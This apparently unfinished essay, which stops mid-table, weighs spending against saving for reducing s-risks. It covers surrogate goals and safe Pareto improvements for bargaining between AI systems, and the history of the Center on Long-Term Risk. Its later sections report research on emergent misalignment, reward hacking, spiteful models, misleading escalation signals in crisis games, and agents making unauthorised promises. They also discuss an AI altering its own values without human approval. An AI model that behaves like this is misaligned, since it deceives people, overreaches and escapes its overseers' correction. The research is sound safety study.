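Early lock-in is a reason to spend now only if present spending can affect whoever ends up in control, which may be very hard for a small group. The entries in the saver's column depend on wealth still buying influence after the transition.

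The case for saving therefore rests mainly on the chance of a long open period, and Forethought's writers give mixed evidence about it. MacAskill thinks the world will probably not delay the widespread acquisition of space resources, and that whoever seizes them first may well keep them. Delaney and Taylor are more hopeful, and expect people to realise before any probes leave that settlers should not have complete freedom to govern themselves. But a few years would be enough for that, and a saver needs longer for her money to grow and her knowledge to improve.

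Suffering-focused writers would weight the scenarios differently. Baumann expects most s-risks to need mature technology, which fits the long open period best. In 2019 he also argued that nobody can have a large lasting influence unless civilisation eventually reaches a steady state with stable values and power, and he was unsure that it ever would. Without a steady state, the effects of early spending would fade, but so might any rules for space that a saver later helped to write. Gloor worries about futures that compassionate people never control, which points to early lock-in. The Center on Long-Term Risk focuses on conflict between AI systems, which also puts more weight on the transition itself.

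### What a saver might buy early

A suffering reducer who mostly saves still has a reason to pay for delay, because delay makes her savings more valuable. In the example, each percentage point of probability that shifts from early lock-in to the long open period adds 0.035 units to the value of a saved dollar. If she spent 5% of her fund on delay, she would have to raise the chance of the open period by about 1.7 points for the remaining savings to be worth as much as the whole fund would have been otherwise. That would be hard for a small group to achieve, but everyone else who wants time to think would benefit too, and the cost could be unusually low.

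MacAskill suggests that any new space law include a clause making travel beyond the Solar System conditional on international agreement. He thinks the clause might meet little opposition because hardly anyone is paying attention to the subject. There are also few experts to convince. Someone who waits for the issue to become important will have better arguments, but will face governments and companies with a great deal to lose.

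He also recommends rules that expire unless governments renew them. Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements started after five years, and these came into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

For suffering reducers, expiry dates are useful mainly for permissions, such as rights to claim asteroids or create new kinds of minds. These rights should lapse unless renewed, since people may learn that using them causes great harm. A ban on creating minds that suffer terribly should stay in force without renewal, because its supporters may have less power by the time it would expire.

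## Safe Pareto improvements: a measure that may have to come early

Parts of space law can probably wait until people know more. Work on bargaining between AI systems may not be able to wait, because the systems could irrevocably bind themselves to their demands during the AI transition. The Center on Long-Term Risk came to this problem after several changes of direction. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) sets out the Center's plan and gives reasons to start the work as well as reasons to postpone much of it.

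### Two demands for 60%

DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that want the same resource. Each can create a successor that must demand 60% of it, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may therefore create such successors before either learns of the other's demand. The demands would then add up to 120%, and neither successor could give way.

Each system could try to avoid conflict by adding an escape clause, demanding 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand. But a system that visibly retreats from high demands will attract them, so each may decide that it is safer to leave the clause out. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the general pattern, in which agents that care about consequences want to commit as soon as possible, even though committing too soon can end in disaster.

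A fair split would avoid the clash, but the two systems may disagree about what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement, or SPI, works without such an agreement. It leaves the parties' demands alone and makes a clash between them less destructive. More exactly, let p be the strategies that the parties would originally have used, and let f turn them into new strategies f(p). Then f is an SPI if, for every p under consideration,

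each party's payoff under f(p) ≥ its payoff under p.

The improvement is "safe" because it holds for every p, so nobody has to predict how the bargaining would otherwise have gone.

Simulated conflict is one example. The parties bargain as before, but if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and honour its result instead of fighting a real one. Single combat between champions is a rough historical precedent. Someone trying to reduce suffering would also require that the simulation contain no minds that suffer.

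An SPI can make conflict less destructive without preventing it. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With an SPI, they make the same demands, but when these clash, both try to seize control without using doomsday devices.

### A small game with numbers

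*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each lets a commission it trusts decide whether to send an army to demand the desert or to yield and keep the army for defence. The table gives the payoffs, with Aliceland's first.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
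| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Either country could also raise no army and send only its leader to demand the desert. If both did this, there would be no war, and the outcome would be worth 1 to each. But an armed country can invade an unarmed one, so neither will disarm alone.

The SPI is a pair of matching instructions. Each parliament tells its commission to raise no army and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3, provided the other parliament does the same. The commissions then face the numbers in the table, so they should demand and yield as they would have with armies. But when both demand, the countries get 1 each instead of fighting a war.

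Suppose each commission would demand the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's only symmetric equilibrium. They would then clash with probability 1/16, and each country would have an expected payoff of 0.75. The SPI raises this by 4 × 1/16 = 0.25, to 1. The parliaments can agree to the SPI without knowing these probabilities. Each country gains 2 in expectation if the commissions would have clashed half the time, and loses nothing if they would never have clashed.

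The benefit depends on both commissions continuing to fear a clash. Suppose Aliceland's commission starts to value a clash at 1, its true worth, while Bobbesia's still values it at −3. Aliceland then always demands, since that is better for it whatever Bobbesia does, and Bobbesia yields. Bobbesia gets 0, less than the 0.75 it could expect without an agreement. It should therefore refuse any SPI that might make its rival bolder.

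### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent withdraws from a market. Bob has given the agent an extra goal of stopping Alice from burning $100, which it cares about as much as stopping the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob loses nothing. Baumann named the idea in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), where he compared the extra goal to a honeypot. For s-risks, the hope is that an AI system would threaten to do something meaningless rather than to make minds suffer.

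Alice needs a reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob's agent could respond to a $100 threat against the surrogate goal as it would to a $105 threat against Bob, so Alice gets the same effect with a smaller threat. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is to the other, which makes the right margin hard to set.

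Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, ran the first experiments with surrogate goals in language models. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and measured whether a model gave in to both equally often. Telling the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly, but splitting the task into three steps worked much better. The model first decides whether it faces a threat to burn money, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and then answers the rewritten version without seeing the original. Training a model on examples made its responses to the two kinds of threat match about as well, but had more side effects. When money might burn for reasons other than a threat, training changed the model's choices by about 9%, compared with 1–5% for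 the three-step method.

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and they could only give in or refuse. Real bargaining allows many other responses, and it is often unclear which response to a surrogate threat would match a given response to an ordinary one. Alice also has to believe that Bob's agent cares about burnt money, which the experiments did not test. Still, this engineering can probably wait, since better models should make it easier.

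### Two ways to lose the option

Even if an SPI would help everyone, early choices could prevent its use. DiGiovanni calls one danger incentive lock-out, in which an early commitment removes the other parties' reasons to agree. Bobbesia's refusal shows how this could happen. An AI that expects an SPI to make any conflict less harmful may raise its demands beforehand, and other systems that foresee this will refuse to agree to it.

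Researchers have not settled what would reassure those other systems. The systems might require only that an AI make the same demands whether or not they take part. Or they might require it to make the demands it would have made if it had known from the start that they would refuse. An AI could meet the first, weaker requirement but not the second, for example by demanding 60% from everyone when it would have demanded 50% without the prospect of an SPI.

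Under the stronger test, early behaviour would matter a great deal. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's example of a person who plans to hand his resources to an AI in 20 years. If he trains his AI systems differently in the meantime because he knows surrogate goals will protect him later, he has already changed his bargaining position.

For the same reason, surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment. An agent that already has the surrogate goal cares about the threats its demands will provoke, so it has a reason to keep the demands moderate. An agent that sets its demands first lacks this reason, because it knows the threats will later target something it does not yet care about. DiGiovanni says "arguably" because the case is more compelling if other systems insist on the stronger test, and nobody has shown that they would.

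The other danger is implementation lock-out, in which an early rule stops later systems from using an SPI. For example, developers might sensibly guard against misalignment by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. But if a war between AI systems killed all humans, a surviving AI could never get permission to adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot possibly reach a human, and thinks it would add very little risk. The risk may be larger than that, because the AI would have to judge for itself whether the exception applied, when nobody could correct it. A misaligned system could also describe many changes to its values as surrogate goals.

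### Reasons to wait

DiGiovanni expects AI systems to use SPIs by default. Every party gains from an SPI, so a system capable enough to cause a catastrophe should also have a motive to look for one. But general progress in AI may not bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways to bargain, or may bring it only after somebody has made a hasty commitment.

The theory is also unfinished. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which each agent would choose to take part in the same SPI. The agents must commit independently, and each must be able to verify how the other would have responded to different commitments. They must also not expect agents who refuse an SPI to bargain harder against those who accept it. DiGiovanni wants to relax or better understand all of these assumptions, and says that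 one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it invites exploitation. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores SPIs that rely on promises others can check afterwards.

New results keep changing which SPIs are available. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows that agents can use SPIs in many more games if they can also promise payments to each other. In one version of Chicken, both drivers lose 9 if they crash. If one dares and the other swerves, they get 5 and 1, and if both swerve, they get 3 each. With payments, they lose 2 each if both dare, get 5 and 3 if only one dares, and get 4 each if both swerve. A developer who had fixed the details of an SPI a year earlier might have missed such improvements.

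Early interventions may also do harm. An AI trained to avoid rash commitments might put off the commitment that an SPI needs, and DiGiovanni warns that attempts to prevent lock-out could have large negative side effects. Even a small risk of causing lock-out could cancel the benefit. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that early choices have a 10% chance of ruling out SPIs, and that a project lowers this to 9.5%. The project does more harm than good if it has more than about a 1-in-180 chance of causing a lock-out that would not have happened otherwise.

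Later AI assistants could take over some of the research. DiGiovanni found current models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, but expects the range of tasks they can help with to grow, perhaps quickly. Later assistants seem suited to studying how an AI's view of decision theory affects its willingness to use SPIs. Questions about timing are less suitable to leave to them, because a group that waits may learn of a deadline after it has passed.

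### What has to happen now

DiGiovanni's compromise is to keep the option of using SPIs open where this is easy, and to leave most decisions about which SPI to use until later. Some parts of the work can wait longer than others.

| Part of the work | Can it wait? |
|---|---|
| Choosing a particular SPI | Mostly, unless surrogate goals have to come before other commitments |
| Finding out which early commitments destroy the reasons to agree | No, because the answer sets the deadline for other work |
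| Keeping developers from adopting rules that block SPIs | No, but it may need only a clause or a checklist |
| Testing how current models reason about SPIs | Partly, since the results may not apply to later models |
| Research on decision theory | Yes, if AI assistants become reliable enough |
| Preparing benchmarks and data for those assistants | Only until the assistants are good enough to use |

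The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to look for clear mistakes by current models, such as advising a user to make an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives. It would share these with safety teams at AI companies. It also wants to persuade the technical staff who make training and deployment decisions to avoid lock-out, through steps as small as adding good material on SPIs to the training data. It does not intend to ask for expensive changes.

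DiGiovanni admits that an open option is worth little if conflict breaks out before anyone uses it. The agenda puts less weight on early adoption because asking companies not to block SPIs is less controversial than asking them to make SPIs a priority. That is a judgement about what companies will accept, and it doesn't address the possibility that surrogate goals have to come first. If they do, keeping the option open would eventually require adopting them.

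The compromise is to postpone the decision but do the work that protects it now, because L_T for that work would collapse once AI systems had made binding commitments. A few researchers can do most of this work, so a donor can fund them and still save the rest of her money.

It also avoids one of the main problems with leaving decisions to successors, which is Tomasik's worry that future people might not share a suffering reducer's values. They don't need to share those values here, because an SPI benefits each party by that party's own standards. Even a misaligned AI has no clear reason to sabotage it. However, the guarantee covers only the parties to the bargain, and an agreement that suits two powerful systems could still be terrible for the minds they control. DiGiovanni's argument about unawareness also raises doubts about whether keeping options open is robustly good.

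### Signs that the window is closing

The danger becomes acute when AI systems can make binding commitments faster than others can verify them. Current models already reason about commitment. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that in simulated nuclear crises, Claude did so explicitly in 85% of games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. But the models' signals were unreliable. At middle levels of escalation, Claude went further than it had signalled 70% of the time.

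In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three leading models played six repeated games in which they announced their moves before acting. Some models treated the announcements as binding and others as non-binding, which led to payoff gaps that lasted through all ten rounds. The models could not truly bind themselves, which suggests there is still time to adopt safe Pareto improvements before AI systems can make binding commitments. Their different interpretations also suggest that systems from different companies could misread each other's commitments once those commitments are binding.

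A more practical warning is that agents sometimes make unauthorised promises. In the workplace simulations of *Trilemma* (2026), agents offered favours to other agents in 31 of 180 cases, and the employee who would have to honour the promise had not approved it in any of them. The offers almost never changed the outcome. They would matter much more if agents could enforce them, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) already tests models that negotiate and write their own contracts, though they perform poorly when the parties' positions are unequal.

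Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes how AI arbitration and enforcement could support early power-sharing deals between rivals such as the United States and China. The same tools could help by making an SPI credible, or do harm by making a demand for 60% irrevocable. It would be a good sign if the tools let each side inspect the other's commitments before they took effect.

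Incentive lock-out may happen without such warning, because a company could spoil the conditions for an SPI through ordinary training decisions that nobody recognises as bargaining. Suffering reducers could therefore decide in advance what event would trigger them to press companies to adopt surrogate goals. A reasonable trigger would be the first time a major developer lets its agents bind their successors, or commit large sums, without a person's approval.

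## The Center on Long-Term Risk's changes of direction, 2013 to 2026

DiGiovanni's agenda is the latest of several that the Center on Long-Term Risk has adopted since 2013. Someone who favours patience could argue that if the people who thought hardest about s-risks kept replacing their priorities, donors who funded the earlier ones may have paid for mistakes that a saver would have avoided. This argument works only if the earlier work produced nothing of value and the priorities changed because the organisation had learned something. Its annual plans and reviews, some of which list its own mistakes, contain a good deal of evidence on both points.

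### From fundraising to research on AI

The organisation started in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute. Tomasik had run a Facebook poll to find a name for it, and he left Microsoft that October to concentrate on research. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, volunteers did all the work in 2013, and spending in 2014 came to $28,422. The institute took an early interest in AI. Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* lists one of its researchers, Kaj Sotala, among the recipients of the Future of Life Institute's first AI safety grants in 2015. Althaus and Gloor's paper on s-risks followed in September 2016.

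For several years the institute was one project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a larger charity in Berlin. In its plans for 2018, the foundation described the institute as a "research and advocacy project" and assigned it the equivalent of five to nine full-time staff. The foundation's other staff raised money for effective charities, partly from poker players, and ran a project on wild animal suffering. They also supported local groups in German-speaking countries and a ballot initiative in Zurich that would have set aside part of the city's budget for development charities.

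At the end of 2018, the two directors decided to give up much of this. In *Our plans for 2019*, Torges and Vollmer (2018) handed the local groups to other organisations and prioritised research on bargaining between AI systems, surrogate goals and macrostrategy (the study of which broad priorities matter most for the long-term future). They listed changing strategy too slowly among their mistakes, since they had kept raising money in a way that suited established charities although they now cared more about individual scholars, research groups and little-known organisations.

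For someone trying to reduce s-risks, much of that fundraising effort was misdirected. The foundation expected to raise more than $4 million for charities in 2018, but only about 15% of that, or $600,000, was expected to go to causes concerned with the long-term future. The rest presumably did good elsewhere but did little to reduce s-risks.

The Center kept building on research from the same years. Baumann's essay on surrogate goals appeared in February 2018, and the Center still works on the idea. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, Caspar Oesterheld developed some of the ideas in his later paper with Conitzer while he worked at the institute. Over eight years, a small early project led to one of the Center's two current agendas.

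The organisation also cut back its public moral advocacy, which may have been the only one of its early activities to do some harm. An older definition of s-risk was so broad that it covered a galaxy-wide utopia in which people had occasional headaches. Many longtermists found this off-putting because it seemed to imply that such a future ought to be prevented. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* (2019) describes four years of effort to improve relations with people whose main concern was extinction. The organisation had shifted from advocacy to research partly because they asked it to, and partly because it thought research was more pressing.

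Funding was also involved. In 2019 the organisation worked with Nick Beckstead of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, on guidelines for writing about the far future. Its own version asked authors to discuss pessimistic views with more nuance. It expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and in that context mentioned a new two-year, $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Outsiders cannot tell how much the organisation changed direction because it had learned that advocacy was less useful, and how much because it had learned what funders would support.

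The group changed its name in March 2020, after moving to London. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that "Foundational Research Institute" had sounded confusing and grandiose for such a small group. Staff and supporters considered over 600 names. They left out "suffering" because academics tended to associate the word with charity or activism on present-day problems.

The turn to AI itself still looks like a good decision. In 2019 the organisation told donors that its priorities made sense if the donors saw at least a 5–10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Ord's current forecast gives about a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2039.

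### Conflict and malevolence

At the end of 2019, the Center published *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda written mainly by Jesse Clifton, then a doctoral student in statistics. It starts from the worry that threats by powerful AI systems, or by people using them, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. Its questions include whether one system or many will dominate, and how such systems could make credible commitments and bargain without destructive conflict. On its *Research* page, the Center still describes this agenda as influential, especially on the SPI work, but calls the broader list of priorities from August 2020 outdated.

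Malevolence became a second focus for the Center in 2020. Althaus and Baumann had written about the long-term risks from malevolent people in power, and the Center planned to compare this problem with AI conflict. It also wanted to find out how an AI system might come to want suffering for its own sake. In 2021 it made less progress than planned because a key staff member was ill for most of the year. By the end of 2022 malevolence was no longer among its main research programmes.

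The Center never published a finding that malevolence mattered less than it had thought, although this looks like a change of mind. The Center soon returned to the question, this time in relation to AI systems. In the 2023 review, Clifton reported work on what might make these systems spiteful, and the current agenda on model personas includes research on when they become spiteful, sadistic or punitive. The 2020 work raised the question several years before the Center had a good way to run experiments on it.

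Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error while they interact, is a better example of work that went out of date. In 2020 the Center was building a collection of software environments and algorithms for it and considering a separate laboratory. By 2022 it had turned to testing large language models, and its plans for 2026 do not mention the collection. It was fortunate that the Center held back, because a new laboratory would have committed far more money to a method that soon mattered less to its work. The skills and theory probably lasted better than the software. In 2021 Center researchers published a workshop paper on what happens when AI systems have different ideas of a fair bargain, which is the problem SPIs are meant to address.

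The largest sums involved in the Center's early work came from a new foundation, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, the foundation acted partly on the Center's advice when it committed $15 million to start the Cooperative AI Foundation, gave $3 million to a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, and invested in Anthropic, then a recently announced AI company.

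The first of these shows that an institution can outlast the research trend in which it began. The Cooperative AI Foundation later helped pay for the Center's experiments on spite in language models, which nobody had planned in 2021. The investment is harder to judge because it supported a company that would build powerful AI. Whether this made s-risks more or less likely depends on how the company affects its competitors and what it does with its own systems. The investment was also much harder to reverse than a research grant.

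In the same review, the Center judged that its best ideas for reducing s-risks were either indirect, such as more research, or "non-robust", meaning that they might do harm. It decided to study the non-robust ideas further before trying them. Its strategy was therefore partly patient, although it was spending nearly all its income.

### Running short of money

Budgets grew much faster than savings in these years. The organisation planned to spend $925,000 in 2019 and about $3.1 million in 2022.

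| Plans for | Main research priorities | Reserves, in months of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Decision theory and bargaining, surrogate goals, macrostrategy | 18 |
| 2020 | Conflict involving AI systems | 15 |
| 2021 | AI conflict, malevolence | 6.5 |
| 2022 | Cooperative AI, cooperation with distant agents, AI forecasting | 8.8 |
| 2023 | AI conflict, tests of language models | 6, after cuts |
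| 2024 | A manual for people overseeing AI, tests of language models | – |
| 2025 | Language-model research to build expertise, strategic readiness | – |
| 2026 | Model personas, SPIs, strategic readiness | 12 (target) |

"Cooperation with distant agents" refers to a theory about agents elsewhere in the universe who reason as we do. If we act partly on their values, this may be evidence that they act partly on ours.

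The Center on Long-Term Risk warned at the end of 2021 that it might face serious difficulties without the continued support of the Center for Emerging Risk Research. A year later, it reported a funding shortfall in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022), which it attributed only to "recent events". It cut its 2023 budget by 30%, and some staff took voluntary pay cuts so that its money would last six months.

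The damage continued into the following year. Clifton reported that the people who ran community building had left, and that the Center could not replace them immediately because its funding was uncertain. Progress in building the s-risk community was therefore slow. Participants rated the community-building programmes highly and some had joined the staff, so these setbacks do not show that the programmes were a mistake.

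In 2018 the organisation wanted 24 months of reserves, and it put money it did not expect to need soon into global shares. If it had kept two years of reserves while it grew, it could probably have hired a replacement immediately. This is a good argument for saving a year or two of expenses, but a weak one for saving for decades, because the loss came from interrupting work already under way.

Poor documentation made staff losses more damaging. The directors admitted in 2018 that they had not done enough to consolidate the institute's internal research, and in 2019 that it had fallen short of its goals for written output. In 2022 the Center had shared only a minority of the year's research on AI conflict with its intended audience, and two other researchers had many ideas they had not written up. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already left for OpenAI. A year later Clifton wrote that the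 group had accumulated "a lot of research debt". Successors struggle to use unwritten knowledge, so the Center lost some of the benefit of acting early, whether or not it had chosen the right questions.

### The change of leaders in 2025

Clifton, the Center's sole executive director since 2023, resigned in January 2025 because he had become increasingly convinced that nobody can tell whether work aimed at s-risks reduces or increases expected suffering. For six years he had considered this work the most important in the world, and he described giving up that belief as a loss. He stayed part-time to help with the transition and also joined Polaris Ventures, a funder, part-time to lead grantmaking on animal welfare. He thought animal welfare was more likely to be worth working on, but was not confident that it was free of the same uncertainty.

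The other three members of the Center's conceptual research team, DiGiovanni, Anni Leskelä and Nicolas Macé, had reached a similar view. The remaining staff and the board had not, and still supported the existing priorities. Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor interim research director. They accepted that they were probably unaware of many important considerations, and that the low probability of s-risks makes it harder to be sure an intervention helps. They still believed the Center's mission should continue.

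The doubts carry some weight because the doubters included the people whose job was to think about such questions. But these four worked in one team and must have influenced one another, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than four separate judgements would be. The colleagues who disagreed had jobs that depended on the answer, as did Clifton, who gave up his position.

The doubt behind the resignation grew out of the Center's own research, not a failed project. In 2021, after long discussions of how attempts to shape the far future could backfire, some staff had begun to study how to make decisions under deep uncertainty. This was endogenous learning, because few people outside the Center had a reason to work out what such uncertainty meant for s-risks, and a donor who saved all her money from 2013 onwards would not have funded any of it.

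The doubts did not end the work, even among those who held them. DiGiovanni stayed and wrote the Center's SPI agenda the following year.

### Building expertise while waiting to intervene

Taylor and Cook planned to focus most of the Center's research in 2025 on one subject that other AI safety researchers would recognise as useful. They considered three: how language models develop personas, how models behave in long interactions with one another, and how to get AI assistants to do strategy research. They intended to choose based on tractability, fit with the team, and opportunities for outside collaboration. Such a choice depends so much on who worked at the Center and what interested other organisations that it is weak evidence about whether the Center's earlier subjects were wrong.

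They chose personas. Niels Warncke, a Center researcher, was a lead author of the original paper on "emergent misalignment", which found that a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. According to the Center, later papers found the same effect after training on examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the measure of its success, and even after training on data that showed no misaligned behaviour.

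The Center then led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, researchers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. The model learns to behave that way when asked and is less likely to do so otherwise. Researchers at Anthropic found that the technique also prevents reward hacking and the wider misalignment that follows from it.

In unpublished experiments that address s-risks more directly, the Center has tested whether a model becomes spiteful after training on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. If it does, ordinary competitive training could produce systems that value harm to others for its own sake, and developers would need to know this before using such training widely.

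A saver would have benefited from part of this research without paying for it, because AI companies built the language models and anyone can now study them. But very few people were asking which traits would make an AI system want to cause suffering. The Center had been asking since 2020 with funding from earlier donors, and its persona research now investigates that question in language models.

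Taylor left at the end of August 2025 to join Forethought. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2025* (2025) attributes her departure largely to ethical differences, since she does not hold a suffering-focused view. She intended to keep contributing to s-risk work when she could, and later co-wrote the nightwatchman proposal with Delaney. Cook then led the Center, with Warncke in charge of empirical research. Neither her departure nor the new leadership arrangement reflected a discovery about which s-risks matter most.

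The other part of the 2025 plan, "strategic readiness", was about when to act. The center aimed to work out the conditions under which an intervention would reliably reduce s-risks, and to hold it back until those conditions were met. Researchers would work through detailed scenarios of AI progress over the next few years and model what each intervention would do in them. They would also look for ways each intervention could backfire and for events that should trigger its use.

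This is probably the most sensible response to the Center's history, because it lets research continue without committing anyone to a premature intervention. It is hard to judge from outside, however, since the Center has kept much of the work private. A group that waits for certain signals should ideally record them in advance. Otherwise, its members can always find a reason to wait longer, or to act out of impatience.

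For 2026 the Center planned to hire one to three empirical researchers, one researcher on strategic readiness and a community coordinator. It also wanted to turn its draft SPI proposals into practical requests to AI companies. In its call for summer fellows, the Center wrote that personas would be a significant focus and that it expected to take at most one fellow for macrostrategy, which includes the study of how interventions backfire. In its latest summer update, it describes two streams of research, model personas and SPIs, and no longer lists strategic readiness as a separate stream.

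### Would a saver have done better?

The organisation's budgets for 2019 to 2022 add up to about $6.8 million. If donors had saved that money at 5% a year, they would have had about $8.7 million in 2026, or 28% more. At that rate of return, the early spending was justified only if the average dollar did at least 1.28 times as much good as a dollar can do in 2026. If a third of the spending produced nothing of lasting value, the average dollar in the other two-thirds must have done about 1.9 times as much good as a dollar in 2026.

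Those ratios are not especially hard to reach, because without the early spending there would be much less to fund now. The best evidence for this is the people the spending supported. The Center's first summer fellowship, in 2020, received 67 applications and led directly to at least four hires and two grants. DiGiovanni received a grant from the Center's fund that year to build up research skills. Cook was a fellow in 2021 and Taylor in 2022. Money invested in 2020 would have grown by about a third by 2026, but it could not have bought six years of experience for people who would have taken other jobs in the meantime.

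Some of these returns went elsewhere, because Kokotajlo and Taylor now work mostly for other causes or organisations and Clifton moved towards animal welfare. The commenter on Cotton-Barratt's essay had this kind of loss in mind.

The history provides far less evidence about direct interventions, because the Center has made hardly any. It has not persuaded an AI company to adopt surrogate goals, and by the end of 2025 it was still drafting the policies it would propose. We therefore cannot learn from its record how often early interventions fail. However, by 2025 the Center had identified circumstances in which promoting SPIs could prevent AI systems from using them. If it had pressed companies to adopt surrogate goals in 2018, when the idea was new, it might have caused this problem. This is the best support in the record for waiting to put ideas into practice, but the record also supports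 early funding for the research that revealed the danger.

### What stable priorities would have shown

Several of the changes would probably have happened even if the Center had learned nothing new. It has had at least five leadership arrangements since 2018. In 2019 it described its long list of topics as a menu from which researchers would choose according to their ideas and motivation, and in 2022 three research leads each set their own priorities. In a group of about a dozen people organised this way, one person leaving can look like a strategic decision, so the number of changes overstates how often the Center found that it had been wrong.

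Suffering reducers as a whole changed direction less than the history of either the Center on Long-Term Risk or the Center for Reducing Suffering suggests, partly because the two groups divided the work. While the Center on Long-Term Risk narrowed its work to AI, the newer Center for Reducing Suffering took up much of the broad work, including moral advocacy. Baumann wrote about surrogate goals in 2018, worked on general risk factors for s-risks as an independent researcher in 2019, and was writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering by 2020. He also served on the board of the Center on Long-Term Risk.

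The Center for Reducing Suffering favours protective factors that should help against many s-risks, such as greater concern for suffering, more cooperation, and safeguards against malevolent leaders. The reasoning resembles that of preventive medicine, where a doctor can advise a patient to stop smoking and lower her blood pressure without knowing which disease she would otherwise develop. Several moderate risks together can also be much worse than one large one. Similarly, a society with little cruelty and reliable institutions should be safer whichever technology turns out to be dangerous.

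Priorities like those Baumann listed in 2020 go out of date more slowly than a collection of software, and donors could still support many of them today. But a programme is also easier to keep when no evidence could show that it has failed. The Center on Long-Term Risk could notice when other systems had overtaken the kinds of AI system it studied, whereas nobody can easily observe whether a campaign for greater compassion has changed the probability of an s-risk a century from now.

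So if the Center had kept the same priorities from 2013 to 2026, that alone would not have shown that acting early was right. It might have chosen well at the start, or it might never have seriously reconsidered. Stability would be evidence that it had chosen well only if the priority had survived changes of staff and technology and repeated attempts to find something better.

Preventing destructive bargaining between AI systems nearly meets that standard. It has been a priority in some form since at least 2018, under every set of leaders and through the shift from game theory and reinforcement learning to language models. This is partly because a few people, including Oesterheld, kept working on the problem after changing employers. The continuity doesn't show that an SPI will ever prevent a war between AI systems. Even so, a donor in 2018 could have picked a research question that was still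 worth funding in 2026, but would have had little reason to trust any particular solution.

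## DiGiovanni's unawareness argument: does it count against waiting too?

Clifton resigned over what philosophers call cluelessness, the lack of any justified view on whether an action does more good than harm overall. DiGiovanni defended the same doubt in four linked posts in 2025, concluding that impartial concern for all beings, wherever and whenever they live, gives no reason to prefer any action to another, however one weighs happiness against suffering. The argument clearly threatens the urgent strategy. It may also threaten the patient one, because saving money and building knowledge have distant effects too.

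### From unawareness to suspended judgement

Someone who wants to reduce suffering over the next million years has not thought of some of the futures that matter and can describe the others only vaguely, a condition DiGiovanni calls unawareness. For example, "AI systems with the wrong goals take over" covers both a world in which they turn all the resources within reach into paperclips and one in which they leave humans 1% of them. Unawareness differs from the uncertainty of a gambler betting on a die, who can list all six outcomes.

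DiGiovanni's *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) sets out a way to compare strategies under unawareness. The altruist lists the futures they can name, adds a "catch-all" for the rest, and uses several numbers wherever the evidence does not favour one. A strategy's expected value is then a set of numbers, one for each defensible combination of assumptions. Under the maximality rule, one strategy is better than another only if it does better under every combination. If each does better under some combinations, the two are incomparable, and an impartial altruist should suspend judgement.

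The ranges have to be wide because people discover new considerations haphazardly, and probably with a bias. For example, a campaign for the welfare of digital minds might prevent mass suffering, but it could also help hostile AI systems win human sympathy and take over. To decide how much more pessimistic this risk should make her about everything she has not yet thought of, a campaigner would have to know how likely she was to notice good and bad considerations. People who like to act may notice more reasons for acting, and what they read and who their friends are also affect which considerations they come across.

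DiGiovanni argues that not knowing the direction of a bias is no reason to set it at exactly zero. This counts against assuming that unknown effects cancel out, as the younger Tomasik did with seat belts. Averaging over the range of possible values does not help either, because nobody can justify the weights. This is mostly not a problem for everyday decisions, because people understand them well enough that the remaining vagueness rarely changes the answer.

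### An s-risk project in ranges

Suppose a project makes AI systems less likely to fight a destructive war. Score the suffering in a future with such a war as 100, and in a future where nobody settles space as 0. Let P be the suffering in a future of peaceful settlement, where some digital minds may still be miserable. The project shifts a probability a from war to peaceful settlement. It may also shift a probability b from no settlement to peaceful settlement, because AI systems that get along are more likely to survive and expand. The change in expected suffering is

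−a × (100 − P) + b × P.

| Assumptions (all illustrative) | a | b | P | Change in expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
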